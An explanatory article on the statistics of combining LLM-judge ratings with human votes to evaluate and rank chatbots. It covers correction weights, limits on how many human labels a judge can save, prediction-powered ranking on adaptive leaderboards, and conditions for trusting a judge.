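0.54 + (0.62 − 0.61) = 0.55

The estimate starts from the human result. The judge's ratings are used only to adjust it by 0.01, because they were that much less favourable to the new chatbot on the 200 sampled comparisons than on comparisons in general. If the judge is poor, that adjustment is mostly noise, so later versions of the method multiply the bracket by a weight λ between 0 and 1.

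The weight λ matters at the accuracy typical of judges of chatbot preferences. Suppose a judge matches 67% of votes, with votes split about evenly and errors equally common in both directions. The 200 votes alone have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Adding the full correction (λ = 1) raises it to 4.1 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. The best weight is about 0.34, which lowers the standard error to 3.3 points and gives an estimate of 0.543. Under the same assumptions about votes and errors, the full correction helps only if the judge matches more than 75% of votes.

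### How many human votes can a judge save?

With evenly split votes and symmetric errors, the correlation r between the judge's choices and single human votes is

r = 2 × accuracy − 1

which is 0.34 for an accuracy of 67%. Even if the judge rates an unlimited number of items at no cost, n human votes with the best weight are worth only

n / (1 − r²)

votes without the judge. For 200 votes and a correlation of 0.34, that is 200 / 0.884, or about 226.

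| Votes the judge matches | Correlation | What 200 human votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.34 | 226 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 267 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 313 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 392 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 556 |

The saving in human work grows slowly at first because it depends on the square of the correlation between the judge and human votes. A judge that matches two thirds of votes saves only about 12%.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had reached the same limit for older metrics. They proved that no unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee a larger saving. Their formula separates the metric's errors from the raters' inconsistency:

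value of one human rating = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many people, and γ is the variance between raters on the same item divided by the variance of that average opinion across items. The 0.34 above is a correlation with single votes, so it already includes the effect of the raters' inconsistency. If γ is 1, a correlation of 0.34 with single votes corresponds to a ρ of 0.48. The formula then gives 1.13, so 200 votes are again equivalent to 226.

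The formula also shows that a better judge can help only so much. For the overall quality of news summaries, γ was 1.00, so even a metric that tracked average opinion perfectly would only have halved the number of ratings needed. In practice, the metrics Chaganty and colleagues tried on summaries and question answering reduced costs by 7% to 13%. Asking people to correct a summary and measuring how much they changed reduced the variance between raters to about a third of that on a rating scale. But each correction cost about $0.40 instead of $0.15, which offset much of the gain.

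*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no method of correcting it can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. For example, suppose each question has two possible answers, and a chatbot and a judge each answer 90% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The judge marks the chatbot wrong whenever their answers differ, which happens on 18% of questions, and the judge is wrong on half of those. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones is 0.39, so the developer still needs 61% as many human labels as without the judge.

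The theorem concerns questions with right answers, so it doesn't apply directly to preferences, where the chatbot has no accuracy to compare with the judge's. The 12% saving is well below the theorem's limit anyway. Under the table's assumptions, a judge would have to match about 85% of human votes to halve the number needed. The best evaluators on PPE matched fewer than 70%.

Savings can be larger when the judgment is more clear-cut. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments to 30 human-labelled searches reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about the precision expected from 48 human-labelled searches alone. Having the judge rate 60,000 more searches instead of 3,000 hardly improved the estimate, because nearly all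 the remaining uncertainty already came from the 30 human-labelled searches.

Divekar also compared three versions of a commercial search system. The judge alone couldn't distinguish them because it overrated all three by similar amounts. Experts spent two hours producing 100 labels, and the estimates corrected with those labels gave a ranking that a live test with customers later confirmed.

Other methods give up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate to get a smaller typical error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often the judge is wrong in each direction and work backwards. If it picks the new chatbot in 75% of the comparisons that people award to the new one, and in 45% of those they award to the old one, then a true preference of θ gives

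judge's result = 0.45 + 0.30 × θ

and a result of 0.62 means that θ is 0.57. But if the second rate were 40% instead of 45%, θ would be 0.63. A few dozen human labels can't distinguish 40% from 45%, so Shen and colleagues restrict both rates to a plausible range estimated from those labels. The best version of their method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

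### Ranking chatbots when the votes aren't a random sample

These calculations assume that people rate a random sample. Public leaderboards usually use earlier votes to choose which chatbots to show next, for example by showing closely matched ones more often. This makes good use of the votes, but some pairs get far more of them than others. Even with many votes, the ranking can remain very uncertain. In October 2026, the confidence range for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1st place to 29th.

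*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the corrected estimate to this situation. Its method, PP-Rank, divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would show that pair. If one pair appears 30% of the time and another 2%, a vote on the second counts 15 times as much. This removes the effect of the platform's choices but makes the estimates for rarely shown pairs very noisy, and the judge helps most with those pairs. The judge's weight depends on how well it predicts the votes, and falls to about zero if its predictions are useless.

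They tested PP-Rank on replies from ten language models, with 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge assessed. They measured how often the data were sufficient to certify the best model correctly:

- 38% of the time when the votes were spread evenly over all pairs
- 52% when the platform concentrated on pairs that could settle the question
- 74% when PP-Rank added the judge to those same votes

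Using the judge alone gave unreliable estimates of the differences in strength between pairs of models. For the worst-estimated pair, its 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value, whatever rule the platform used to choose pairs. The large number of judgments made the intervals narrow, and the judge's bias centered them on the wrong values. PP-Rank's intervals contained the true value at least 87% of the time. An earlier version of prediction-powered inference, which ignores how the platform chose the pairs, did nearly as well when the platform chose pairs almost evenly but failed badly otherwise.

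In this experiment, however, a reward model voted in place of people. It scored both replies and chose the higher one, or a tie if the scores were close. PP-Rank's intervals were 19% narrower than those from votes alone, so each vote gave as much precision as about 1.5 votes alone. With a judge that matched only 67% of human votes, that figure would be 1.13, so the gain with people could be considerably smaller.

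Sargent and colleagues also prove that a platform can't phase out human voting completely. If people's choices are partly unpredictable and the chance of showing them a particular pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved method can keep estimating that pair's win rate at the usual precision, however good the judge is. In a smaller simulation with four models, a perfect judge let the platform cut its costs by 53% by showing expensive models less often. A medium-quality judge allowed a 14% cut, and an uninformative one allowed almost none.

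### Conditions for relying on a judge

The evidence that a judge can fully replace human raters is strongest when it has something definite to check against, such as a reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models, which compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and marked each as right, partly right or wrong. Three experts did the same and agreed closely with one another, with an average kappa of 0.80. Of the models, 27 agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, including one with only 12 billion parameters. There is no comparable result for open-ended preference, where people agree much less and no model passed as a replacement for human raters on MT-Bench.

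A judge is also safer when people strongly prefer one chatbot. If people prefer chatbot A 60% of the time, a fairly small bias is enough for a judge with 67% accuracy to reverse the order. If they prefer A 80% of the time, a judge with the same overall accuracy reverses the order only if it agrees with fewer than 61% of the votes for A and more than 92% of those for B, which would be a very conspicuous bias. But developers need the judge least in such cases, because large preferences take fewer human votes to detect. About 100 votes are enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split, while a 52% preference takes about 2,400. Adding the judge to a human sample would reduce the 2,400 to about 2,100.

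The validation items have to resemble the ones the judge will rate later. A judge that passed on last year's chatbots, or on short questions in English, may make different errors on a new chatbot or on long conversations in Hindi. Pooling results across chatbots can also hide errors. The metrics in DSTC12 consistently overrated one chatbot out of six, which a test on pooled conversations from all six could have missed. Calculating the average difference between human and judge ratings separately for each chatbot helps to reveal such errors. If the judge overrates one chatbot by 7 points and underrates another by 2, applying the same correction to both would leave a 9-point error in the comparison. In partial use, the 200 comparisons that people rate must also be a random sample of the kind the judge rates.

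A validation result no longer holds once developers train a chatbot on the judge or use its scores to choose between versions. Chaganty and colleagues describe an early case from a summarisation competition. Teams tuned their systems for ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, until the scores were indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human ratings had hardly improved. ROUGE's earlier agreement with people no longer applied because the summaries had changed. Having people rate a new sample of the trained chatbot's replies would still give an unbiased estimate of how much people like them. The judge would probably reduce the number of ratings needed by less than before, because training tends to produce replies on which the judge and people disagree.
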